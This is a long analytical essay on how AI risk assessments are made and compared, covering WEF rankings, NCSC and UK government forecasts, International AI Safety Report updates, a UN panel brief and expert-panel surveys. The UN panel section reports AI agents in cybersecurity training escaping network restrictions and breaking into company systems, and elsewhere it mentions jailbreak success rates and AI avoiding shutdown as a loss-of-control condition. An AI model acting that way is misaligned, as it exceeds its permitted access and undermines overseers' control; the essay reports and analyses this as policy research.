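Falling scores for other risks explain almost none of AI's rise in the 2026 edition. Only geoeconomic confrontation scored lower over ten years than over the shorter period. It dropped from 1st place to 19th, and overtaking it accounts for just one of the 25 places AI gained. State-based armed conflict dropped from 5th to 12th, although its score did not fall, because other scores rose more. AI also needed a higher score to climb, since at 3.50 it would have ranked well below geoeconomic confrontation, which scored 4.57 over ten years.

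Respondents may see AI's dangers as distant, but the World Economic Forum suggests another explanation for the low two-year rank, which is that they may have counted AI's present harms under other headings, such as misinformation or armed conflict. Misinformation and disinformation ranked 2nd over two years and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI plays a part in both. Someone who worries about faked videos in the next election can rate misinformation 7 and AI 3 without inconsistency. The World Economic Forum's *We asked experts about the greatest risks facing the world* used the 2025 ranks to raise the question of whether people were complacent about AI in the near future. The question is fair, but the ranks can't answer it while the categories overlap so much.

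In a separate survey, the World Economic Forum asked over 11,000 business executives in 116 economies to name the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country in the next two years. AI was among the top five in 20 countries. Geoeconomic confrontation, which led the experts' two-year ranking, was among the top five in only 16. The two surveys covered the same period but differed in their respondents, question and list of risks. This suggests that AI's 30th place in the experts' ranking depends a good deal on how the Forum asked the question and whom it asked.

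Respondents seem to expect AI's harms to grow more than most other harms, but the breadth of the AI category and its overlap with other risks probably exaggerate the change in rank. The survey gives no way to measure how much each factor contributes.

### Why ranks cannot become probabilities

The conversion formula can't be applied to the Forum's results because they contain no probabilities. They rank risks, and a risk's rank depends on every other risk in the list. For example, three risks might have yearly chances of 5, 4 and 2 per cent. If the first two fall to 1 per cent, the third moves from last to first, though its own chance hasn't changed. If all three chances double instead, the ranks stay the same.

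Ranks also don't show how close the scores are. Even if the average scores of the 33 risks spanned the whole scale from 1 to 7, neighbouring risks would be less than 0.2 points apart on average. Where scores are close together, a small change in opinion can move a risk several places.

The underlying scores are no better for this purpose, because they measure severity. A respondent could give a 7 to a disaster with a 1 per cent chance and a 3 to a nuisance that is certain to happen. Others may have given the disaster a lower score because it was unlikely, since the question asked about "likely" impact. The scale also has no fixed unit, so the difference between a 3.50 and a 5.28 can't be converted into deaths or lost income.

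The percentages for 2026 are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent thought AI had a 30 per cent chance of causing a crisis and war had a 31 per cent chance, AI would get no votes. The votes must add up to 100 per cent because each person has only one, but the probabilities of the 33 risks need not, since several crises can happen in the same year.

The *UN Global Risk Report* comes a little closer to what a reader needs. It ranks risks by a measure that combines perceived likelihood with severity. The 2026 edition, based on a survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries, also reports when respondents expected certain risks to occur, and 36 per cent expected a large-scale war within a year. That is useful information about timing, but it isn't a 36 per cent chance of war. If those respondents thought war 60 per cent likely and everyone else thought it 10 per cent likely,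 the average probability would be 28 per cent.

### Checks before comparing two assessments

Two published assessments rarely differ only in the period they cover, so the first check is whether both are about the same event. An assessment that counts AI-written propaganda as an AI risk will produce a higher figure than one that counts it as misinformation. A risk's name can also change between editions. The Forum renamed "cyber espionage and warfare" as "cyber insecurity" in its latest survey, so the risk's move from 5th to 6th place over two years may partly reflect the new wording.

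The start date needs equal care. The Forum collected its answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and labelled the two-year results "2028". The start of 2028 is 27 months after the survey closed, and the end is 39 months after. If an editor relabelled a two-year forecast of 5 per cent as "by 2028", a reader could take it to cover either period. At a constant hazard, the original forecast implies 5.6 per cent over 27 months and 8.0 per cent over 39.

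Severity thresholds can hide even larger differences. The Forum's definition of a global risk requires harm to a "significant proportion" of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. The study by Saeri and colleagues uses a million deaths as one of its thresholds for a catastrophe. That would be about one person in 8,000, so an event could easily meet the study's threshold without meeting the Forum's. A shorter assessment can also give a higher probability if its severity threshold is lower. If the five-year chance is 10 per cent for losses above $100 billion and 2 per cent for losses above $1 trillion, and the hazard is constant, the two-year chance of losses above $100 billion is 4.1 per cent, about twice the five-year chance of losses above $1 trillion.

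Finally, both assessments should make the same assumptions about policy. The Forum's question about severity specified none, so one respondent may have assumed strict regulation by 2036 and another no regulation. Such assumptions can have a large effect on a forecast. For example, experts might think an incident has a 16 per cent chance over five years under present rules and a 4 per cent chance under strict new ones. If they consider the new rules as likely as not, their overall forecast is 10 per cent, but if asked to assume no new policy, they will say 16 per cent. Policy assumptions tend to matter more in a longer assessment, because governments have more time to change the rules.

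## How short-term assessments and rapid updates are made

Many problems in comparing assessments start at the drafting stage, with the choice of event, dates and assumptions. A two-year assessment leaves little time to fix a vague question, so it makes sense to narrow the question first. The drafters can then gather evidence, state their assumptions, grade each judgement on a probability scale and say who should act. The NCSC's two assessments of AI and cyber attacks include all of these steps, although both give little detail on who should act.

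### Making a two-year assessment

The first of them, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out on 24 January 2024. It assessed how AI would change the effectiveness of cyber operations over the next two years, and what that would mean for the threat. The agency left out attacks on AI tools themselves and the risks of building those tools into other systems. This kept the question manageable, but a company planning to connect a chatbot to its customer records would have found nothing about the risks of doing so. The May 2025 edition covered these subjects but excluded influence operations. Readers can therefore use the two editions to identify a trend only in the subject they share, which is how AI helps people break into computer systems.

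To narrow the question further, the agency divided attackers into three groups and their work into five activities, then estimated how much AI would help each group with each activity. Novices would gain a great deal in phishing, from a low base, and nothing in lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network). Highly capable states were best placed to use AI for advanced malware. A security manager can look up the attackers she worries about, which is more useful than a single verdict on the whole threat. But the estimates range from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift", and these levels are not defined, so nobody can tell how much phishing would have to improve for the uplift to count as significant.

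A two-year assessment relies mostly on evidence about the present. In 2024 the NCSC reported that attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree, and judged that they would almost certainly continue to use it for scouting targets, phishing and coding. More advanced uses required money, good training data, and expertise in both AI and hacking. Few groups had all of these, so the agency thought such uses unlikely before 2025. This reasoning suits a short horizon because constraints that exist today will often still exist next year. It is less reliable over longer periods, and the agency itself saw a realistic possibility that these constraints would matter less as better models spread.

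Secret intelligence probably helps most with estimates that few outsiders know enough to make. For example, the NCSC judged there was a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware to train an AI model to produce new malware that security filters would miss.

In the first edition, the NCSC expected AI to help only modestly with finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, because that work would still depend on human experts. In the second, published sixteen months later in May 2025, it judged that the most significant development was highly likely to come in this area, although skilled attackers would still need to stay involved. A reader who relied on the first edition for the full two years it covered would have missed this change.

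In the 2024 edition, the NCSC also explicitly assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the period. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could surpass people at most intellectual tasks. It said a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malware and exploit unknown flaws, and advised keeping the assumption under review.

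Stating the assumption openly was good practice, but the definition is nearly circular. Its threshold is also so high that AI could become much better at hacking without breaching the assumption. It would have been more useful to name a warning sign that would lead the agency to revise its judgements, such as an AI model finding many unknown flaws in widely used software.

The 2025 edition has no such assumption. The agency warned that technical surprise was likely, and made one of its main judgements conditional on defences. If they lag or don't change, there is a realistic possibility that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. A reader who needs an overall probability must also estimate how likely that condition is, and how likely greater vulnerability is without it. For example, if there is a 70 per cent chance that defences lag or don't change, and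 a 10 per cent chance of greater vulnerability if they keep up, the overall chance is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 10, or 34.5 per cent, taking 45 per cent as the middle of "realistic possibility". That is "unlikely" on the same scale.

The UK government's October 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* includes the bands of the scale and words its judgements in the same way.

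| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5 per cent |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20 per cent |
| Unlikely | 25–35 per cent |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50 per cent |
| Likely or probable | 55–75 per cent |
| Highly likely | 80–90 per cent |
| Almost certain | 95–100 per cent |

Because there are gaps between the bands, an analyst has to choose one band or the other. The words can still mislead someone who hasn't seen the table, since "unlikely" covers risks as high as one in three, which an organisation would be unwise to ignore.

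A fixed scale also doesn't make a judgement informative. Five of the seven graded statements in the 2025 edition's key judgements are "almost certain", but some of these would be hard to prove wrong. One is that AI will lead to more frequent and intense cyber threats. The NCSC doesn't say by how much, so even a tiny increase would make it correct. Another, that insufficient security will give capable attackers more opportunity, is close to a truism. The judgement that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 is much more informative, because it concerns something definite that may or may not happen.

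The last step is to say who should act. The NCSC wrote both editions for almost everyone who uses a computer at work. Some judgements imply an obvious response. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days by 2025, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further, so whoever runs a system should install fixes faster. But the agency set no deadline, named no responsible official, and referred readers to separate guidance for practical advice.

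One argument for this separation is that analysts who also recommend policy may start to adjust their judgements to suit it. A ministry that commissions an assessment can keep the roles separate by having somebody else write a covering note that gives each judgement an owner and a date for the response.

### Two British papers from October 2023

The paper that lists the scale's bands covers only the main risks and stops at 2025. The UK government explained that the scope was limited because progress was rapid, experts did not agree on how to measure and compare AI models, and the technology could do so many things that its effects on safety and security were hard to assess.

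That reason concerns how far ahead the authors thought they could see, not what their readers had to decide, so the paper alone would have been a poor basis for slow decisions. But in the same month GO-Science issued a longer-range companion, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), which looks as far as 2030. It lists much the same obstacles, including the pace of development and the disagreement about measurement, but it keeps the long horizon and mostly doesn't state likelihoods for the end of it.

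| | Short-range paper | Longer-range paper |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | To 2025, with some judgements for the next 18 months | To 2030 |
| Scope | Safety and security risks of generative AI, excluding military uses | Future abilities and risks of the most capable general-purpose models; existing risks only in brief |
| Evidence | Intelligence assessments, research, expert views, open sources | Desk research and more than 50 experts, April to September 2023 |
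| Form of the findings | Mostly judgements on the probability scale | Expert views, main uncertainties and five scenarios |
| Example | AI unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 | Too little evidence to rule out an existential threat |

The short paper could rank risks because its scope was narrower. According to the paper, generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones over the following 18 months. Digital risks such as fraud and cyber attacks were the most likely and would have the highest impact to 2025, with risks to political systems catching up. Open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by then. An official could have used these judgements straight away to decide where to send investigators or money.

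The assessment was less careful about some claims beyond its main horizon. It stated that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, but "could" isn't on the probability scale, and no outcome would prove the claim wrong. It handled another distant matter better. It gave a realistic possibility that generative AI would speed up fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology by 2025, and added that any resulting increase in risk would probably come later. A short assessment can at least flag such a risk for study in a longer one.

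*Future Risks of Frontier AI* says little about when AGI might arrive. The experts GO-Science consulted gave estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science regarded quantitative forecasting as a limited tool because it requires assumptions about the future, can leave out matters such as regulation and public acceptance, and often gets the speed of technological progress wrong. The longer paper does set out the conditions under which AI systems could threaten humanity's existence. They would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off. Many experts considered this highly unlikely. The short paper says almost nothing on the subject, noting only that experts disagreed on whether generative AI was a stepping stone to AGI.

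The longer paper gives likelihoods for some of its judgements, mostly those about the near future. It said the leading models were almost certain to become more capable over the next few years, provided developers could still get the data, computing power, money and skills. For 2030 it used scenarios, including short versions of GO-Science's first set, which appeared before the full scenario report. A document can use both methods if readers can tell which claims carry a likelihood.

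Studies that look far ahead can also be done under time pressure. GO-Science completed its study in about six months and thanked its experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines".

### Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report

An assessment like the NCSC's is still about the future, while rapid updates mostly report what has changed since the last full edition. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. The first Key Update, a shorter supplement to the report, followed nine months later. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that significant changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly report.

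In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) give reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as their main example. These models were new in January and their implications were uncertain, but by October millions of people were using them every day. Among the developments that followed, the Key Update reported that the best models solved over 60 per cent of the problems in a set of real software engineering tasks, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. It also reported that several companies had released new models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

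The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that the number of companies with a published framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12. Attackers who used specially written inputs to try to get round a model's safeguards still succeeded about half the time if they had ten attempts.

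Each update covers only part of the subject, which made it possible to produce two in two months. But when an update doesn't mention a risk, it is hard to tell whether nothing has changed or nobody looked. The second Key Update avoids this problem in one case by stating that it leaves out society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which the full 2026 report will cover. Reporting a lack of change is also useful, because an update that listed only changes would give the impression that everything was changing. The first Key Update, for example, reports that overall figures for jobs and wages had barely moved, although many people had started to use AI for knowledge work, especially coding.

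Reports of change also depend heavily on the baseline. The first Key Update reported that the best AI systems could complete software tasks of over two hours with 50 per cent reliability, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported a rise in the same kind of measurement from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. The first comparison suggests a nearly sevenfold increase and the second a threefold one, although they describe the same trend.

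Two publications can also give different baselines. For FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems, Bengio and colleagues put the top score at about 10 per cent at the start of 2025, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI later gave 19 per cent for January of that year. They may have counted different models or different parts of the test. Either way, each new edition should repeat the old figure, with its date and source, beside the new one.

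Even a rapid update goes out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the best FrontierMath score at about 25 per cent in October 2025. By the time of the UN panel's first report, nine months later, the best score was 88 per cent.

### The UN panel's preliminary report and first brief

When the UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI, it asked for an annual summary report and for thematic briefs whenever the panel considers them necessary. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and their reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

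The General Assembly also restricted the panel to non-military matters, so the panel doesn't discuss autonomous weapons or the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. A defence ministry should not be reassured when the panel doesn't mention a danger.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel first met in March, which left about three months to produce the report. In that time, its members met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They aimed for broad consensus and did not expect each member to endorse every point. The report has no stated time horizon beyond an intention to help governments act over "the coming months and years". Its next annual edition is for the second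 Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

Wording written in three months can influence policy for much longer. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train it. He expects this omission to carry over into policy because governments around the world will refer to the panel's report. He concedes that the panel elsewhere traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and the report also describes how a few private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. The omission is thus largely confined to the definition, but legislators may copy a definition without the pages that qualify it. Salvaggio doesn't blame the timetable, but a panel in a hurry would do well to review its definitions first.

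The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work, but an incident prompted one on a different subject. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past their network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, about two months after the incident ended.

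The panel could work so quickly partly because it drew on existing work: disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and earlier research. It also avoided questions it had no means of answering. The brief separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It offers options from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cyber security instead of recommendations. The panel published it as an unedited advance version and promised to list earlier versions beside later ones, which lets readers see what has changed.

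The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was bolder than its brief, declaring that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". It came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. One incident can show that a safeguard failed but not that safeguards in general are failing, although the panel could point to other research on agents with unintended goals. More people will read a press release than a brief, so whoever limits the claims in the brief should also limit them in the press release.

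In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the panel chose this incident over others. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and only weak rules against shortcuts, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. Tucker and colleagues would therefore treat the case as one of careless security and corporate liability. They argue that the panel's focus on misaligned agents shifts the blame from the company to the model.

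The panel had already partly answered this. According to its press release, the immediate lesson was that basic cyber security practices had been overlooked, and the brief discusses liability and the difficulty of proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. But the panel was more concerned about training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals. Both explanations can be true, because a company can be careless with a system that also behaves in ways nobody intended.

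The objection to the choice of case is harder to answer, because an assessment built around one incident can show that something is possible but not how common it is. The panel acknowledges that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. That would be a reason to follow the brief with a survey of many incidents, which would take longer.

### What a short horizon gains and loses

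Short assessments can make specific claims that later editions can revisit. In October 2023 the UK government thought it unlikely that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. The wording differs, so the comparison is rough, but two groups of official analysts gave a similar danger about the same odds over successive periods. Two scenarios without likelihoods can't be compared in this way.

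Short-term assessments can also be checked sooner. The two years covered by the first NCSC assessment ended in January 2026, so analysts can already compare its judgements with events, years before they can do the same for the 2030 scenarios. Analysts who learn early that they were wrong can correct their methods in the next edition.

An assessment can be checked against later events only if it names something to check. The NCSC ended its 2024 assessment by saying that if cyber operations grew in volume, complexity and impact, this would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. But attacks might increase because more people had turned to crime, or appear to increase because victims had begun to report them more often. A better indicator would track more directly how AI helps attackers, such as the typical number of days between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation.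 The agency could publish this figure and predict what it will be in two years.

Readers can also use short assessments immediately. Five months after the NCSC's 2025 edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cited its judgement, changing "almost certainly" to "95–100% confidence". They also changed its subject from cyber intrusion by attackers of all kinds, including states, to cybercrime. A short judgement with a probability attached is easy to quote on its own and easy to distort, which is a good reason to put the definition in the same sentence.

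Slow trends are probably the most serious thing that rapid updates miss. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out that people need time to fit AI into their work, and that researchers need more time to collect data on the effects. A rapid update will therefore include a new test score months or years before it includes a change in wages. The UN panel notes a similar gap in research on how AI affects society, where the evidence consists of "snapshots" and misses how the effects build up over time.

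Risks can accumulate across short assessments. Suppose three successive two-year assessments each give a 30 per cent chance to an event that has not yet happened. Each assessment rates the event "unlikely", but at the start of the six years the chance that it would happen at some point was 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, which is "likely" on the same scale. A reader relying on these assessments for a six-year decision would underestimate the risk, even though each assessment was correct.

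Repeated short-term assessments can show a trend if each edition reports the same few slow indicators, such as employment in exposed occupations, even when they have not moved. The Key Updates do this only in part, because they focus on subjects where much has changed. Repetition doesn't help readers whose lead time is longer than the assessment's horizon, as with the three-year safeguard. A sentence on what lies just beyond the horizon helps them a little, and a companion paper like the one from GO-Science helps more.

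Sudden breaks are a problem for assessments over any time horizon. Short assessments usually extend present trends, so a single break can upset most of their judgements at once, whereas a scenario exercise may have included the break among its possible futures. However, two years should bring fewer surprises than ten, and the next edition of a short assessment soon follows. The NCSC warns that technical surprise is likely, which gives organisations a reason to keep some resources in reserve but doesn't specify what to prepare for.

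The UN brief suggests letting an event trigger an extra assessment instead of waiting for the next scheduled edition. This works best when the event is visible and somebody has already investigated it. If a company had kept a similar incident secret, the panel would have had nothing to assess. Any agreement on what triggers an assessment should therefore include a duty to report incidents.

Publishing quickly also leaves less time for review. The Key Updates dealt with this by covering less in each publication while keeping the full report's review arrangements, including technical feedback from an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries. The UN panel instead published its brief before editing it. Outside scrutiny came within about two weeks, in a reply from Tucker and colleagues, but by then the High-Level Week for which the panel had timed the brief was over. Readers who act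 on an early version may never see the corrected one. A publisher that releases an early version could mark the findings that outside experts have already checked, so that officials know which ones they can safely use for a decision that week.

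## Five-year expert studies and repeated panels

An assessment that looks five years ahead relies mostly on judgement, because nobody can yet collect data on that period. Organisers can gather that judgement once, in depth, or return to the same people repeatedly. Since 2025, two large projects have each taken one of these approaches. One project's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is about 20 per cent, and the other's is 1 per cent or less. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions they asked.

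### The MIT-led Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran the three rounds of their Delphi study in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. In the first round, experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In later rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments from other experts, and summaries written with a language model's help. One expert changed some ratings after reading comments that traced severe harms to companies cutting corners on safety to compete.

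For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert might give 60 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic", which would mean a 10% probability of a catastrophe by September 2030. The study's headline figures are averages of these probabilities.

"Catastrophic" covered ten areas of harm, with some thresholds set as quantities, such as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses, and others as descriptions, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues admit that these may not be equally bad, since lasting authoritarian rule over the whole world might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

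The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95 per cent interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
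|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 16.9–26.4 | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 per cent | 15.1–27.5 | 12 per cent |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 per cent | 12.1–24.8 | 11 per cent |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 per cent | 12.0–21.6 | 7 per cent |
| False or misleading information | 12.8 per cent | 8.9–18.1 | 5–10 per cent |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10 per cent. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above that level: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). No risk fell below 5 per cent.

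Mitigation cut the figure for competition by nearly three-fifths but the figure for concentration of power by only about two-fifths. Two experts' comments may explain the difference. One thought that developers could reduce competition fairly easily, for example by setting up a joint insurance company and policing each other through it. Another called the concentration of power "stubbornly persistent", because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it. But the definition of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately brief, so the two may have had quite different policies in mind.

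Adding the percentages together would be a mistake because the risks overlap and one disaster could set off another. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The 10 per cent line also isn't a natural boundary. The interval for false information extends below it, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents these estimates with less caution, stating that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability, although the figures are expert judgments rather than measurements.

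The financial threshold causes a bigger problem. Some experts read it as a running total, averaging $20 billion a year, and one of them wrote that scams using AI already cost more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a $100,000 job for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that went well overall. Experts who read the threshold this way could give "catastrophe" a high probability without expecting any sudden disaster. The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down.

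The panel also rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. It rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The experts agreed far more about the extremes than about the middle of the scale. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of the ratings met the study's test for consensus, but where it was "moderately vulnerable", only 14 per cent did. Saeri and colleagues set no consensus test for the severity of harm, and the experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was.

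### Whether five years was the right choice

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was near enough for experts to use visible trends and far enough away to include sudden changes in AI's capabilities or use. They thought that a three-year horizon would make people focus too much on current systems, and that 10 to 15 years would add uncertainty without making the results more useful. The six experts who tested the questionnaire agreed.

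The experts' comments support the claim about visible trends. They pointed to fraud losses, lawyers who had filed court documents with invented citations, and drone warfare in Ukraine. One expert projected the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete and concluded that by 2030 the best models would reliably do work that takes a person 40 to 80 hours.

The claim about sudden changes is harder to test, because every expert answered for the same five years. Whether that period is long enough depends on when the change comes. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defined as a system that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in that case a 25 per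 cent chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so on this view the largest change in capability will probably come long after a five-year study ends. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaders of frontier AI companies expect human-level or superhuman AI much sooner, between 2026 and 2029. If the leaders are right, a five-year study will include the change, but today's trends will be a poor guide to what follows it.

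Some harms would occur only after the five-year period. One expert in the Delphi study thought that catastrophic decisions about the rights of AI systems were reasonably likely, but in the 2030s. Another feared that people would gradually lose control over important decisions, and suspected that all the opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might come within the next five years. A five-year probability of harm would understate the case for acting on such a risk, because most of the damage would come later.

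The stated reason also concerns only what experts can judge, not lead times. When the study came out, four years and three months of its horizon remained. A safeguard that takes three years to build, if started that month, would provide about 15 months of benefit within the period. Legal obligations that took as long as the EU AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, about six and a half years, would apply only from around the end of 2032, more than two years too late to affect the result.

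Five years is still a reasonable compromise for ranking risks, which was the purpose of the study. The main weakness is that the experts gave a single probability for the whole period, so a reader can't tell whether they expected the danger in 2026 or in 2030. A second question about the first two years would have helped, but the experts already had a lot to answer.

### Who answered, who left and how much they had to judge

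Members of the Delphi panel needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, although 79 per cent of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Universities employed 45 per cent of those who named an employer. Only 12 people worked for governments and nine for the companies that build the most advanced models.

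Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, found through a database of experts or a colleague's recommendation, and 163 (20 per cent) took part. Other participants volunteered through a public form or heard about the study through professional networks, and there is no way to know how many people saw it and ignored it. The team acknowledges that volunteers may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

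The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to MIT, did not influence the data or the analysis. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel. With 272 people on the panel, those two could hardly have changed the averages much.

Dropout may matter more. In total, 214 people, or 79 per cent, completed all three rounds, which is respectable for such a long questionnaire. But averages can move when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If a panel starts with an average of 20 per cent, and the 21 per cent who leave had an average of 10 per cent, the average among those who stay is 22.7 per cent. The team has published its data, so readers can check how much the discussion changed opinions by comparing answers across rounds from the people who completed all three.

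Of the 24 risks, the experts rated the severity of only those they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems and just 34 rated environmental harm. This was sensible, but the ranking therefore compares different groups of people as well as different risks. If specialists in one field are more pessimistic by temperament, their subject ranks higher. The 12 per cent figure for environmental harm with mitigation also comes from very few people.

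The workload was still heavy. Experts had to give 38 numbers for each risk: ten for severity (five levels under each of two conditions), 21 for the vulnerability of seven kinds of people or organisation and 14 economic sectors, and seven for the responsibility of the same seven kinds. The average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight risks, and so had to give about 320 numbers in the first round. Fatigue encourages round figures, and one participant wondered how much of the difference between the two conditions came from a habit of subtracting 5 or 10 points. Later rounds came with earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

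In the one question that covered the whole list, the team asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27 per cent chose that risk. Excessive reliance on AI came 8th in this list and 20th by expected severity. The simpler question probably reflects worries that the severity scale leaves out, as well as that autumn's news.

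A commissioner with a smaller budget could ask everyone this simple question and request detailed probabilities only for the five or six risks that matter for the decision.

### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP. Murphy and colleagues describe a plan to question the same people every month for at least three years and to return to old questions from the second year. When they wrote, the panel had 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. It also included superforecasters and members of the public.

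Recruitment was at least as hard as for the Delphi study. The institute's lists for the four groups of experts contained about 4,000 names, of whom 280, or 7 per cent, had completed at least one survey. The rest of the 339 presumably came through other routes, such as recommendations and *Time* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. Murphy and colleagues correct for uneven recruitment by giving more weight to answers from types of people who were less likely to join, and report that this left their main conclusions unchanged. The weighting can adjust for visible characteristics, such as a person's field, but not for how worried someone was before signing up.

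Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and superforecasters spent 90. Part of their pay depends on accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real opinion. One example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. Suppose you believe an event has a 20 per cent chance. If you report 20 per cent, your expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. If you play the danger down and report 5 per cent, it is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or about 0.18. This incentive works only if someone can score the answer within a few years, so it does little for a question about 2100.

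The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asks about near dates as well as distant ones. In its survey of May and June 2026, it asked for forecasts of the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress was slow, the median expert expected $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031. If it was rapid, the figures were $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. The actual losses for 2026 will be known fairly soon, and the panel members whose forecasts were close will deserve more attention on 2031.

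The panel also gives a range for many of its forecasts, not just a best guess. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the total variation in these answers, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49 per cent. A survey that asked each expert only for a best guess would have missed about half the uncertainty.

A few questions have no outside source to settle them, so the institute lets the panel decide. For one of these, it asked people to predict what percentage of LEAP members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 per cent, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But if everyone were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", there would be no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected the wording after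 readers pointed out the mistake. A commissioner should read the question before using a percentage from a survey.

### What changed when the panel answered again

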